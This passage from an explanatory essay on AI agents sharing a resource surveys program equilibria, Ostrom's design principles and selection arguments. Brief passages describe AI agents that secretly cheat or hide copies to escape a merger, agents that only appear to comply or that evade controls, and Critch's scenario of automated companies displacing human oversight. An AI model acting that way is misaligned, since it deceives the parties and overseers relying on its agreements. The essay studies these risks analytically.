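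If the probability of cooperating outright is 1%, an average of 100 programs run before the chain ends. Against an opponent that always defects, the program defects 99% of the time. In Oesterheld's dollar game, the defector keeps its $1 and has a 1% chance of receiving $3, so it gets $1.03 on average, compared with the $3 it would have gotten by cooperating.

Raising the probability to 20% would shorten the average chain to 5 runs, but the defector would then get $1.60. Cooperation is still the better choice as long as the probability is below two-thirds.

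The same approach works for two agents in the running example. Suppose each agent's program takes 30 units outright with a probability of 1%, and otherwise runs the other agent's program, taking 30 if that program takes 30 and 40 if it doesn't. Two copies of this program get 1,800 each, while an agent that always cheats against it gets at most about 1,604.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In his setting the players meet only once, and the simulations take the place of earlier rounds.

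Simulation avoids the main difficulty with proofs, since a program can run a neural network without understanding it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that if one player submits a simulation-based program and the other a proof-based FairBot, the programs cooperate and neither player gains by switching programs. However, the simple simulation program doesn't extend directly to three or more players, because each simulation would have to start several others.

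Researchers call both repairs "robust", but Oesterheld acknowledges that the word has no formal definition. An extra space should clearly make no difference, but it is less clear how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time, or one that cooperates in a slightly different way than the program was designed for.

### What computers have checked

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check theirs. They wrote out a specific proof system and formalized the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small core program verifies each step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Lean checks the agents' reasoning, so the researchers don't have to trust it, but people still have to confirm that the basic definitions describe the intended programs.

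The checked results include the cooperation between two copies of DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code produces the other program. In the researchers' proof system, making the same swap in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

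The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. If both cooperated, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout would produce the same match with the players reversed, but with both defecting, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out mutual defection. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects, while CUPOD cooperates. This holds for any search limit that the two programs share.

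They also found a mistake in the earlier work. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit, it defects against everyone. If the program defects, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true because the program doesn't cooperate. A proof of this condition would make the program defect, which would make the condition true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so the program finds it and defects. If specialists can misjudge a program of a few lines, companies may struggle to predict how agents with much larger programs will treat one another.

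Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. In the other nine, one program's choice depends on whether it can prove, within its limit on proof length, that another program's search failed. Nobody knows in general how long such a proof has to be.

They then studied which programs players would choose from a set of eight, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each payoff is 1 less than in Oesterheld's dollar game, so mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives 0. The equilibria fall into three groups. In one, players always cooperate, and in another they always defect. The third contains a single symmetric equilibrium in which players randomize over three programs, cooperate with each other 11/18 of the time, and get 1.5 on average.

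In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of them.

To see which equilibrium a population might reach, the researchers simulated many players meeting at random, with more successful programs becoming more common. Every population that started with a random mixture of the eight programs ended up cooperating fully. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to the open question about proof length, 95.9% of populations with the eight programs cooperated fully.

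This result suggests that agents may settle on a good equilibrium without anyone choosing it for them. But it depends on which programs are available at the start, and it covers two-player games in which each program sees the other's exact code. Agents with only partial information about each other may behave differently.

### Agents that learn

Unlike short programs that search for proofs, modern AI systems have huge numbers of parameters that are adjusted in training. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) adapts the idea of agents that read each other's programs to systems of this kind.

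In their simplest model, each of two players has a number *θ* that it can adjust. An S-shaped curve converts a player's own number plus *γ* times the other player's number into its probability of cooperating. The coupling *γ* measures how strongly each player responds to the other's number, and at *γ* = 0 the players ignore each other.

Each player then repeatedly adjusts its number in whichever direction raises its own payoff. When both start out cooperating about half the time, Todorov and colleagues prove that they initially move toward cooperation if *γ* is above this threshold, and toward defection if it is below:

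*γ*\* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*)

*T* is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, *R* from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection, and *S* from cooperating with a defector. In Oesterheld's game these payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the threshold is 2/6, or one-third. Cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the other $3. If a player becomes slightly more likely to cooperate, the other's probability of cooperating rises by *γ* times as much, which is worth 3*γ* dollars to the first player for each dollar of cost. The first player gains when 3*γ* is greater than 1.

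Similarly, suppose that whenever one of the ten agents adjusts its number to take one more unit, each of the other nine takes *γ* more. The value of every unit then falls by 1 + 9*γ* instead of 1, so an agent that takes *x* units stops taking more when a unit is worth *x*(1 + 9*γ*). All ten take the same amount, so 120 − 10*x* = *x*(1 + 9*γ*), which gives *x* = 120/(11 + 9*γ*).

| Response of each other agent (*γ*) | Each takes | Each gets |
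|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10.9 | about 119 |
| 1/3 | about 8.6 | about 294 |
| 1 | 6 | 360 |

So even a partial response recovers most of the loss. The agents need to match one another unit for unit only to reach the full 360.

The threshold of Todorov and colleagues, however, describes only the direction in which players first move. A separate test is needed to tell whether they end up at an equilibrium. The simple model also fixes *γ* in advance, so a player in it can't gain an advantage by becoming less responsive.

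In a more flexible version, small neural networks determine how the players respond, and training can adjust the networks too. Players that started with a strong enough response to each other ended up cooperating, but those that started with no response didn't reliably learn one. Selfish training might not produce this responsiveness, so developers may have to build it into their agents.

### Merging into one agent

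The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested that AIs could go further and merge into a single agent. In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 mailing list post, he compared two AIs with two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of this work, but a merged company has to keep its managers and employees working toward its goals.

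Dai thought AIs might avoid this last problem. Two of them could build a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, which measure how much each values different outcomes, and then transfer everything they own to it. Each would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

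If the ten agents in the running example merged this way with equal weights, the new agent would produce the full 3,600 and the trap would disappear.

If the weights are equal, however, the merged agent has no preference about how to divide the 3,600. If one original agent's weight is even slightly larger than the others', the merged agent maximizes the weighted average by giving that agent everything. The original agents would therefore still have to bargain over the division and write it into the merged agent's goals.

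Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. He noted that this might stop when only two groups remained, because no third party would be left.

Merging might be harder to enforce than Dai supposed, because software can copy itself. An agent could join the merger while a hidden copy keeps taking units from the commons. People can't escape their agreements as easily, because each has only one body.

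A deeper objection is that advanced AIs may not have utility functions that anyone can combine. Even if a neural network acts as if it were maximizing something, its goals may be spread through the network in a form that is hard to write down.

Dai replied that the AIs could merge without writing their goals down. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode the goals and optimize for a weighted average of those parts' outputs, though they would probably need to understand the parts to agree on the weights. If some AIs' goals were too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate, he saw no reason why other AIs couldn't have separable goals and be nearly as intelligent. Those AIs could merge and outcompete the rest. This argument works only if the gains from merging outweigh any capability an AI loses by keeping its goals separable, and nobody has measured either.

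## The optimistic case for institutions: rules that users make and enforce themselves

Merging ends the conflict by leaving only one agent. People who share a fishery or an irrigation canal can't merge or inspect one another's code, yet many such groups have used institutions to avoid overuse for long periods. Optimists think AI agents could do the same and run their rules with less effort than people do.

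### What Ostrom found in the field

Ostrom (1990) argued in *Governing the Commons* that users of a shared resource could build stable institutions of their own. Many scholars and officials had concluded from Hardin's essay that governments had to step in because users could not save the resource themselves.

Elinor Ostrom's research group at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies to find those with enough detail to compare. One set covered 44 groups of inshore fishers, none of them under government management. As Ostrom recounts in *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), her Nobel Prize lecture, 33 of these groups had informal rules about who could fish where and how they had to limit their catch. The other 11 had no organization.

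State control sometimes made things worse. Many developing countries nationalized land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, which left local rules without legal standing. The governments then lacked the money and staff to monitor use, so in practice the resources were open to anyone, according to Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*. She acknowledged that many groups of users had also tried to manage resources themselves and failed.

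Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful groups had in common. Her team found 27 kinds of rules about who could use a resource and 112 about what they could take, but none that reliably went with success. She then looked for broader features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked. This produced eight design principles:

| Design principle | Failure it helps prevent |
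|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Outsiders take what the members save |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Quotas ignore a drought, or some users do the work while others benefit |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | Rules ignore what users know and go out of date |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Cheating goes unnoticed, or guards neglect their work |
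| Graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated or serious violations | A minor lapse destroys cooperation, or serious cheating continues |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Disagreements grow until the arrangement collapses |
| Government respects the users' right to make rules | Officials override local rules, so users stop following them |
| Several layers of governance for large resources | One group's overuse ruins the efforts of its neighbors |

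Graduated sanctions are much milder than the punishments game theorists often assume. Under a "grim trigger", for example, everyone stops cooperating for good after a single violation. Ostrom's group found no community that used one.

In the running example, if one of the ten agents takes a seventh unit by mistake, the others lose 6 each. A grim trigger would then cut every agent's payoff from 360 to 119 in all later rounds. A small fine could correct the mistake and leave the agreement in place.

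### Irrigation in Nepal

Farmers near the head of an irrigation canal can take water before it reaches the farmers at the tail. In Nepal, many groups of farmers govern their own canals. They agree on rules at annual meetings and talk informally in between. They appoint monitors and penalize people who break the rules.

Wai Fung Lam compared these canals with ones that government agencies ran. He measured the condition of the canals, how much water reached the tail in different seasons, and the crops. The farmers' systems did better on all three, even after he allowed for environmental differences. The advantage held in a later, larger set of 229 systems.

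Ostrom notes that farmer-run systems with crude canals of mud, rock, timber and sticks supported higher yields than government systems with modern concrete and iron headworks, so better equipment doesn't explain the result. But farmers who already get along may be more likely to govern their own canal, so some of the difference could come from the farmers rather than their rules.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

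Experiments can separate the effects of talking from those of punishment. In the basic version, eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a market that paid a fixed return and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group put more in.

The payoffs have the same form as those in the running example, with 72 in place of 120. The group earns the most when its members put a total of 36 tokens in the shared market, but in the Nash equilibrium each person puts in 72/9 = 8, for a total of 64. That equilibrium yields about 40% of the greatest possible gain from the shared market.

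Without communication, people did about as badly as theory predicted, or worse. Ostrom reports that groups reached 37% of the maximum when each person had 10 tokens per round. With 25 tokens each, they reached −3%, so they would have earned slightly more by leaving the shared market alone.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested three ways to improve on this. The "covenants" are agreements that people reach by talking, and the "sword" is the power to fine one another.

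After ten rounds, participants could talk face to face about what to do before making their choices in private. Nobody enforced their promises, so standard theory predicted no change. They also saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had cheated. Talking still greatly increased returns, more than doubling them in games of this kind. Participants often kept their promises, and when the total was too high, they scolded the unknown cheats.

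Participants who couldn't talk could pay a fee to fine someone else. Many did, although theory predicted that nobody would. Most fines went to people who had taken too much, though a few looked like revenge by people who had been fined. The fines raised the group's earnings before costs, but people punished too much, so the group's returns were substantially lower after subtracting the fees and fines.

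Other groups could talk and then decide whether to have fines. Those that adopted their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum after subtracting the fines, the best result in any of these experiments, and rarely had to fine anyone. Since these groups chose to have fines, they may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the figure probably overstates how much fines would help an average group.

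A field experiment in Colombia also found that letting people talk could limit harvesting better than outside rules. Villagers decided how much time to spend harvesting from an imaginary forest. In five villages, they could talk to one another. In five others, a new regulation limited everyone to the amount that was best for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers under the regulation harvested more than those who could talk. Ostrom connects this with other evidence that outside rules can make people less willing to cooperate, but the low chance of inspection may also have contributed to the result.

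### Testing the design principles

The design principles came from cases Ostrom already knew, so they needed testing on others. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and coded 77 cases. The studies' average support for the principles was 3.73 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive).

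For each case, the reviewers also recorded whether management had succeeded and which principles were present. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the totals vary. The table shows six of the eleven features they tested.

| Feature | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
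| Monitors of any kind | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Several layers of governance | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every feature was more common in successful cases, although the link for layers of governance was weak enough to plausibly be chance. Accountable monitors had the strongest link with success. Having monitors wasn't enough, as 10 of the failed cases had them too.

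These are correlations, and the cause can run the other way. One study of 95 village-managed forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition. The study concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were already in trouble.

Most of the harshest criticism that Cox and colleagues found was theoretical, but they accepted that the principles are incomplete. Some critics think trust matters more than formal rules. Others doubt that lessons from villages apply to much larger systems, which Cox and colleagues didn't test.

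### Who pays for punishment?

Rules need enforcement, which creates a second commons problem. Everyone benefits when somebody punishes a cheat, but the punisher bears the burden, so each user would rather leave the punishing to someone else. Researchers call this the second-order problem.

Suppose stopping one of the ten agents from taking a seventh unit requires giving up 20 in payoff. The other nine gain as a group, since this saves them 54 in total. But an agent that gives up the whole 20 saves only 6 for itself, so no selfish agent will do it.

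A bigger violation might give one agent enough reason to act alone. If the cheater takes 33 units, each of the others loses 162, far more than 20. Even then, each would prefer that another agent give up the 20.

The laboratory participants partly solved this problem by punishing others even when doing so cost the punisher money. Selfish software agents have no such tendency unless someone builds it in. Communities have found two other solutions that depend less on goodwill.

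Users can monitor each other as a by-product of using the resource. In a Peruvian irrigation system that Cox and colleagues describe, farmers water one section of land completely before moving to the next. This saves water and keeps farmers nearby when their neighbors irrigate, so they can see who takes too much without making a special trip.

The other is to pay someone. If the ten agents split the cost of 20, each pays 2 to avoid a loss of 6. An agent could still refuse to pay its share, so the group would need to make payment a condition of using the resource.

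Paid monitors also need a reason to do their job. Cox and colleagues compare two forests in Nepal that both had guards. In Jylachitti, every household helped pay two guards, and the villagers supervised them. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, villagers didn't supervise them, and overharvesting was becoming a problem. The municipality had also banned all harvesting, although villagers had traditionally collected fallen twigs for firewood and leaves for animal bedding. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the overharvesting was due to less accountable guards and how much to a rule that suited users badly.

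### Why AI agents might run rules more cheaply

AI agents that share a server could also get monitoring as a by-product. Every request passes through the server, which can log who used what. The server could therefore check every request, whereas the Colombian villagers had only a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in any round.

Reliable monitoring would allow much smaller penalties, making it easier to start with small sanctions, as Ostrom's communities did. An agent gains 53 by taking a seventh unit and 729 by taking 33 units, so if the server always catches it, any fine above the gain will deter it. With a 1 in 16 chance of inspection, the fines would have to exceed 848 and 11,664. The second figure is more than an agent earns in 32 rounds of cooperation, and many agents might be unable to pay it.

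Software could also apply the penalties automatically. It might give a warning for the first violation, charge a fee for the second and suspend access after the third. Or it could refuse to supply a seventh unit. No agent would have to pay to punish another, and a cheat would have nobody to take revenge on. The agents would still have to share the cost of building and maintaining the system.

Agents could update their rules more often than farmers who meet once a year. Suppose the server loses capacity, so that a unit is now worth 90 minus the total instead of 120 minus the total. The best total falls from 60 to 45. The ten agents' joint value is 1,800 if they keep taking 6 units each, and 2,025 if they vote to cut their quotas to 4.5. A group that could vote within seconds would lose very little before it adjusted.

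Writing the rules as code would let agents test them before adopting them, such as by simulating how a new quota would work on a busy day. It would also ensure that the same rule applied to everyone. But code can handle only situations that its authors anticipated. Some farmers in Peru normally share water according to what their fields need, then switch during droughts so that every household gets enough to survive. A program that lacked the second rule would keep dividing water the usual way while some households went without. Agents would still need a way to appeal a decision, perhaps to a person, and to change a rule that had stopped working.

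If the server's owner writes the rules alone, the agents aren't governing themselves. This may matter less for software than for people, because outside rules can weaken people's goodwill, while a selfish agent has none. The owner may still know less than the users do about which tasks are urgent or which limits are practical.

Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that even well-behaved agents need institutions when they share computing power, codebases or databases. They also think people should have a say in the values these institutions embody, even if AI systems eventually design and run them. This is a position paper, so the case that enforcement takes little effort still depends on how language-model agents behave when they can sanction one another.

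### What AI agents may lack

The communities Ostrom studied often limited access to people who lived nearby and had a long-term stake in the resource. Members knew one another and expected to meet again. Cox and colleagues recount an argument by the political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor that success depended on this "community of mutually vulnerable actors", which allowed users to follow the design principles. AI agents may not belong to such a community.

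The group of AI agents sharing a resource may change constantly as companies start and stop agents. A server can partly manage this by requiring registration and limiting the number of users. It also needs to identify users, because an expelled agent could return under another name or send a copy. Credentials tied to a person or company would help if the server could verify them.

Agents may not have a long future together either. Suppose the group permanently excludes any agent that cheats. A cheating agent gains 729 once, then loses 360 in every later round. An agent that expects to need the resource for at least three more rounds would lose overall by cheating, but one that exists only to finish a single task may have no later rounds. Developers could address this by attaching the record of violations to the agent's owner, so that cheating would affect the owner's future agents.

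An agent also needs something to lose. One solution is to require a deposit of more than 729 before it can use the resource, which it forfeits if it cheats. This works even if the agent will never return. But it could exclude users who can't afford the deposit, and someone trustworthy has to hold the money and decide whether an agent has broken the rules.

Deposits can't fully replace dependence on the resource. A village with one canal has a strong reason to maintain it, whereas an agent that can switch servers may care little about the one it leaves. Cox and colleagues report similar problems in communities with closer ties to outside markets, whose members may depend less on the local resource and have less reason to cooperate.

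Engineering also works better for some resources than for others. A server can refuse requests from agents that haven't registered or paid a deposit. Human attention is harder to protect this way because agents can reach people through email, phone calls, social media and many other channels. A group that agreed to limit its messages on one channel would still have to stop everyone else from using the others.

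## The skeptical case: competition without a common enforcer

Bargains, readable programs and rules all require agents to take less than they otherwise would. Skeptics ask what happens when some agents hold back, others don't, and nobody has the power to make everyone comply. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent that restrains itself earns less than a competitor that doesn't.
2. Markets, users or replication then favor the unrestrained agent, so agents like it become more common.
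3. The companies and governments that could enforce restraint are competing too, so they face the same pressure.
4. Agents can therefore understand the trap perfectly well and still not get out of it.

### How selection removes restraint

Suppose some of the ten agents in the running example always take 6 units, whatever the others do. The rest take whatever suits them best.

| Unrestrained agents | Each unrestrained agent gets | Each restrained agent gets |
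|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 360 |
| 1 | 1,089 | 198 |
| 4 | about 282 | about 101 |
| 7 | about 163 | about 77 |
| 10 | about 119 | – |

In every mixed group, the unrestrained agents earn more than the restrained ones. Suppose that ten new agents replace the old ones after each round, and that owners copy the old agents in proportion to their payoffs. If the first group has one unrestrained agent, the second will have about four on average, the third six or seven, and the fourth about eight. A fully restrained group is three times as rich as a fully unrestrained one, but this doesn't protect it, because agents here compete to be copied only with others in the same group.

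The economist Robin Hanson modeled an extreme case in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which colonists spread between stars. They land at an "oasis", build up resources there and launch "seeds" toward other oases. Nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it.

Suppose each colony at the leading edge produces two surviving colonies on average. Some colonists could then launch sooner or build faster seeds, accept fewer survivors, and still not die out. Their descendants would become the new leading edge. This can continue until each colony produces only one surviving successor on average, however many seeds it launches. By that point the colonists are using their whole surplus to stay in front. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

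Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects natural selection to shape AI agents. Evolution requires variation, a way for traits to persist, and differences in how well variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt agents to different tasks and copy the designs that succeed. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. He expects the second agent to do better in general because it has more options, even if it rarely breaks the law. He also thinks many AI generations could pass in minutes, so selection could work much faster than it does on living things.

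### Why seeing the trap may not help

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) calls situations of this kind multipolar traps. Competitors find that they can gain more of one thing, such as profit, by sacrificing something else they value. Alexander argues that once one of them does this, the others must do the same or lose their place to someone who will. He uses "Moloch", a name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for a system that everyone keeps going even though they all hate it.

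Alexander names spare resources, physical limits and coordination among the things that have held these traps back, and he expects technology to weaken all of them. Optimists about AI agents instead expect technology to make coordination much easier.

Andrew Critch tells a story about such a trap in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies that adopt software to make management decisions outcompete those that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. In one version, governments demand detailed reports from these companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their rules or decline. Eventually the companies use up or destroy resources that people need and machines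 don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch tells several versions of the story, with companies automating management first in one and engineering first in another, but they all end the same way because the competitive pressure is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. Shutting down or fixing a single company might not stop it. He would also try to reduce the pressure itself, and he thinks the problem is tractable.

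Critch's story supplies the skeptics' third step, but competition between rule makers doesn't always weaken rules, and Critch cites research on cases in which it raised standards. Suppose one server enforces quotas and another doesn't. If overuse hurts only a server's own users, agents will prefer the server with quotas, where they earn 360, to the one without, where they earn 119. Lax rules have the advantage when the harm falls on someone else, like the people who need drinking water in Critch's story.

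### When rivals share the benefits

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents the most developed recent version of the selection argument. It models competing AI lineages, groups of agents that share the same underlying technology. Some agents use part of their resources to help people, while others use everything to copy themselves. Help may leave people better able to support AI, but every lineage can benefit from that support, including those that never helped. Helpful lineages therefore give up resources they could have used to copy themselves, while their rivals do not.

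Selection can still favor helping if people specifically reward the agents that help. In the model, a single failure can hit every agent in a lineage, and people can choose to restore the lineages that treated them well. Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times but improves its chances of being restored after a failure. This advantage depends on people identifying the helpful agents accurately enough, and it disappears if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves.

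Identifying the helpful agents also takes effort, and people who make no effort may benefit just as much from the resulting good behavior. Lo and Zhao show that when everyone shares the benefits equally, selection favors people who leave the work to others. Ostrom's villagers faced the same second-order problem when someone had to take on the burden of punishing. The practice can survive if people who do the work get some extra benefit from it and enough people already take part.

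Penalties can also fail. Lo and Zhao find that when people judge agents imperfectly, very strong penalties can favor agents that only appear to comply or that evade the controls. Even if penalties produce good behavior, it can erode once the controls end unless people keep rewarding it.

### When agents use commitment against each other

Optimists hope that commitment will hold agents to a deal, but Hammond and colleagues call it "dual-use". A hacker who holds someone's data for ransom is more likely to get paid if he can prove that he will restore it once paid. And if an agent commits itself to cooperating, others may exploit that commitment.

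Agents may even race to commit first, because the first to commit can gain at the others' expense. Suppose the ten agents have no agreement, and one irrevocably binds itself to take 60 units. The other nine then do best by taking 6 each. At that level of use a unit is worth 6, so the committed agent gets 360 and the others get 36 each. But if two agents bind themselves to 60 units at the same time, they use 120, every unit becomes worthless, and all ten agents get nothing. In the original trap, each would have had 119.

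Irrevocable commitments also make mistakes hard to correct. Hammond and colleagues cite "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated. The threat was credible because the system was automatic and hard to call back, but this would also have made a false alarm more dangerous. They suggest restricting the kinds of commitments AI agents may make and designing agents that can renegotiate when circumstances change.

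More generally, they warn that AI can remove practical barriers that now limit selfish behavior. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, then cancel all but one when its user decides where to eat. Few people would bother to do this by phone.

### When selection is weak

Selection needs time and variety, so Hanson assumes that colonists differ in what they value, that colonies can act on their own values, and that the process runs long enough for the fastest to dominate the frontier. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe, points out that his colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Civilizations that settle distant places directly would go through only a few generations.

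The pressure for speed may also be uneven. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a 1998 mailing list exchange, Wei Dai asked Hanson whether competing regions would feel it only at their borders, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) wrote that how our descendants treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His prediction of a wildfire therefore holds only if coordination fails.

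AI agents could go through many generations quickly, but their developers don't have to copy whichever agent earns the most. Even when success determines what gets passed on, cooperation can survive. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which language-model agents played a repeated social dilemma and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined. The outcome therefore depended partly on the model, though the experiment used 2024 models in a simple game.

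### Restraint that depends on others

The agents in the table above hold back whatever the others do, which makes them easy to exploit. Dai has replied to arguments of this kind that he expects cooperation to spread through some mechanism that makes it mutual, not unconditionally. Agents capable of this benefit from one another's cooperation. He sees that as a large competitive advantage, so he expects designers or evolution to produce agents that are good at it. Hendrycks agrees that reciprocity could emerge among AIs, but thinks people would eventually have too little to offer to be included.

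But conditional restraint isn't enough to outcompete other agents. With the ten-agent program described earlier, a single unrestrained agent brings everyone back to 119, so selection favors neither the conditionally restrained agents nor the unrestrained one.

The cooperators can outcompete unrestrained agents if they keep their gains to themselves. Suppose ten cooperators reserve one of two identical servers, and ten unrestrained agents use the other. The cooperators get 360 each, while the unrestrained agents get 119 each. If owners again copy agents in proportion to their payoffs, the cooperators' share of the population rises from half to about three-quarters in one generation.

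Dai's reply therefore works only if cooperators can recognize one another and exclude outsiders from the gains. Outsiders who aren't excluded can join the cooperators' server and profit from their restraint, like the eleventh agent in the running example. And if cooperators can't recognize one another, an unrestrained agent can pose as a cooperator, replace one of the ten, and get the cheat's 1,089.

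Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose impostors are rare, and each one gets onto the cooperators' server with probability *q* in any round and otherwise gets 119 on the other server. Its average payoff is 119 + 970*q*, which exceeds a cooperator's 360 only if *q* is above about one-quarter. Cooperators therefore do better than impostors as long as they keep out more than about three in four.

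Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, tested a related idea with simulated farmers built on a language model. Each farmer has a short constitution and grows either barley or hops. It must trade with a grower of the other crop to make beer, then decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in new farms. Farmers can read a partner's constitution and refuse to trade. They also revise their own constitutions between rounds. Farmers that invest more tend to take over more farms.

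Farmers who shared with humans and traded with anyone soon gave way to selfish ones. Those who traded only with other sharers lasted longer. But sharers who will trade with anyone can still spread because they lose fewer trades, and their spread gives selfish farmers more partners. Chassang therefore tried a stricter constitution that also rejects partners who are too tolerant. Sharing lasted longer still, but it collapsed more steeply once selfish farmers were established.

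A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose strict farmers make up a share *p* of the population, trade only with each other, and send half their beer to humans. If each successful trade gives a farmer one unit of beer, a strict farmer invests *p*/2 units on average. A selfish farmer can trade only with other selfish farmers and keeps all its beer, so it invests 1 − *p*. The strict farmers therefore grow faster only if they make up more than two-thirds of the population. Below that share, they lose more growth by sharing beer and refusing trades than the selfish farmers lose by being excluded.

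Chassang's "pragmatic" enforcers share and exclude others only when they form a large enough majority. They sustained more sharing, and for longer, than the other types. This supports Dai's view that conditional cooperators can survive where unconditional ones can't. But a pragmatic farmer in the minority behaves much like a selfish one, so pragmatism is better at preserving cooperation than at starting it.

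Agents sharing a server have an easier problem than Chassang's farmers in one respect, because agents that hold back benefit one another, while the farmers give up growth for the benefit of humans. Even a small group of agents can end up better off by holding back if it has a server to itself and can keep others off it.

Skeptics expect recognition and exclusion to fail for three reasons. Agents may be unable to verify what other agents will do, which would let impostors in. Agreements that work for a few agents may fail when there are many, each with information that the others can't check. And the resource may run out before the agents agree on who can use it and how much each can take.

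## Whether agents can verify what other agents will do

In the running example, an agent gets 360 by keeping the agreement and 1,089 by secretly taking 33 units. If the others foresee the cheating, they abandon the agreement too, and the cheater gets about 119. So whether an agent does better by keeping the agreement depends on how often the others would foresee its cheating.

### How good detection has to be

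If the others catch a cheat with probability *p*, cheating yields 1,089 − 970*p* on average, which is less than 360 only if *p* is above 729/970, or about 75%.

This assumes that the cheat learns whether the others have caught it and can adjust. If it has to choose without knowing, taking 33 units could leave it with a payoff of −369, because everyone else might be overusing the resource too. It would take less to limit that risk, and it would do better by being honest once the chance of detection passed about 63%.

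The agents could use a fine instead. The others then keep to 6 units whether or not anyone cheats, and a cheat keeps its 1,089 but pays the fine if they catch it. The fine deters cheating only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is at least 729.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed | Rounds of honest income |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 729 | about 2 |
| 75% | 972 | about 3 |
| 50% | 1,458 | about 4 |
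| 10% | 7,290 | about 20 |
| 1% | 72,900 | about 200 |

A large fine can make up for poor detection, as long as agents can pay it. Threatening to abandon the agreement can't make up for poor detection, because a cheat would still be left with at least 119.

False alarms also lower payoffs. Suppose ten agents abandon the agreement for a round whenever an inspection flags one of them, and each honest agent has a 1% chance of being flagged by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm in a round is about 10%, and the average payoff falls from 360 to about 337. If the error rate is 10%, about two rounds in three have a false alarm, and the average falls to about 203.

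### When programs see only part of each other

In the program games described earlier, each program reads the other's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, where a program receives only a list of programs that its opponent might be, with a probability for each. This belief might come from querying the other agent without seeing inside it, or just from knowing which company built it.

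They adapt DUPOC, the program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The new version adds up the probabilities of all the programs on the list that provably cooperate with it, and cooperates if the sum reaches a fixed level, which they call its caution. With a caution of 0.8, it cooperates if it assigns an 85% probability to its opponent being a cooperator. If the opponent defects anyway, the new version is exploited, which can't happen to the original DUPOC.

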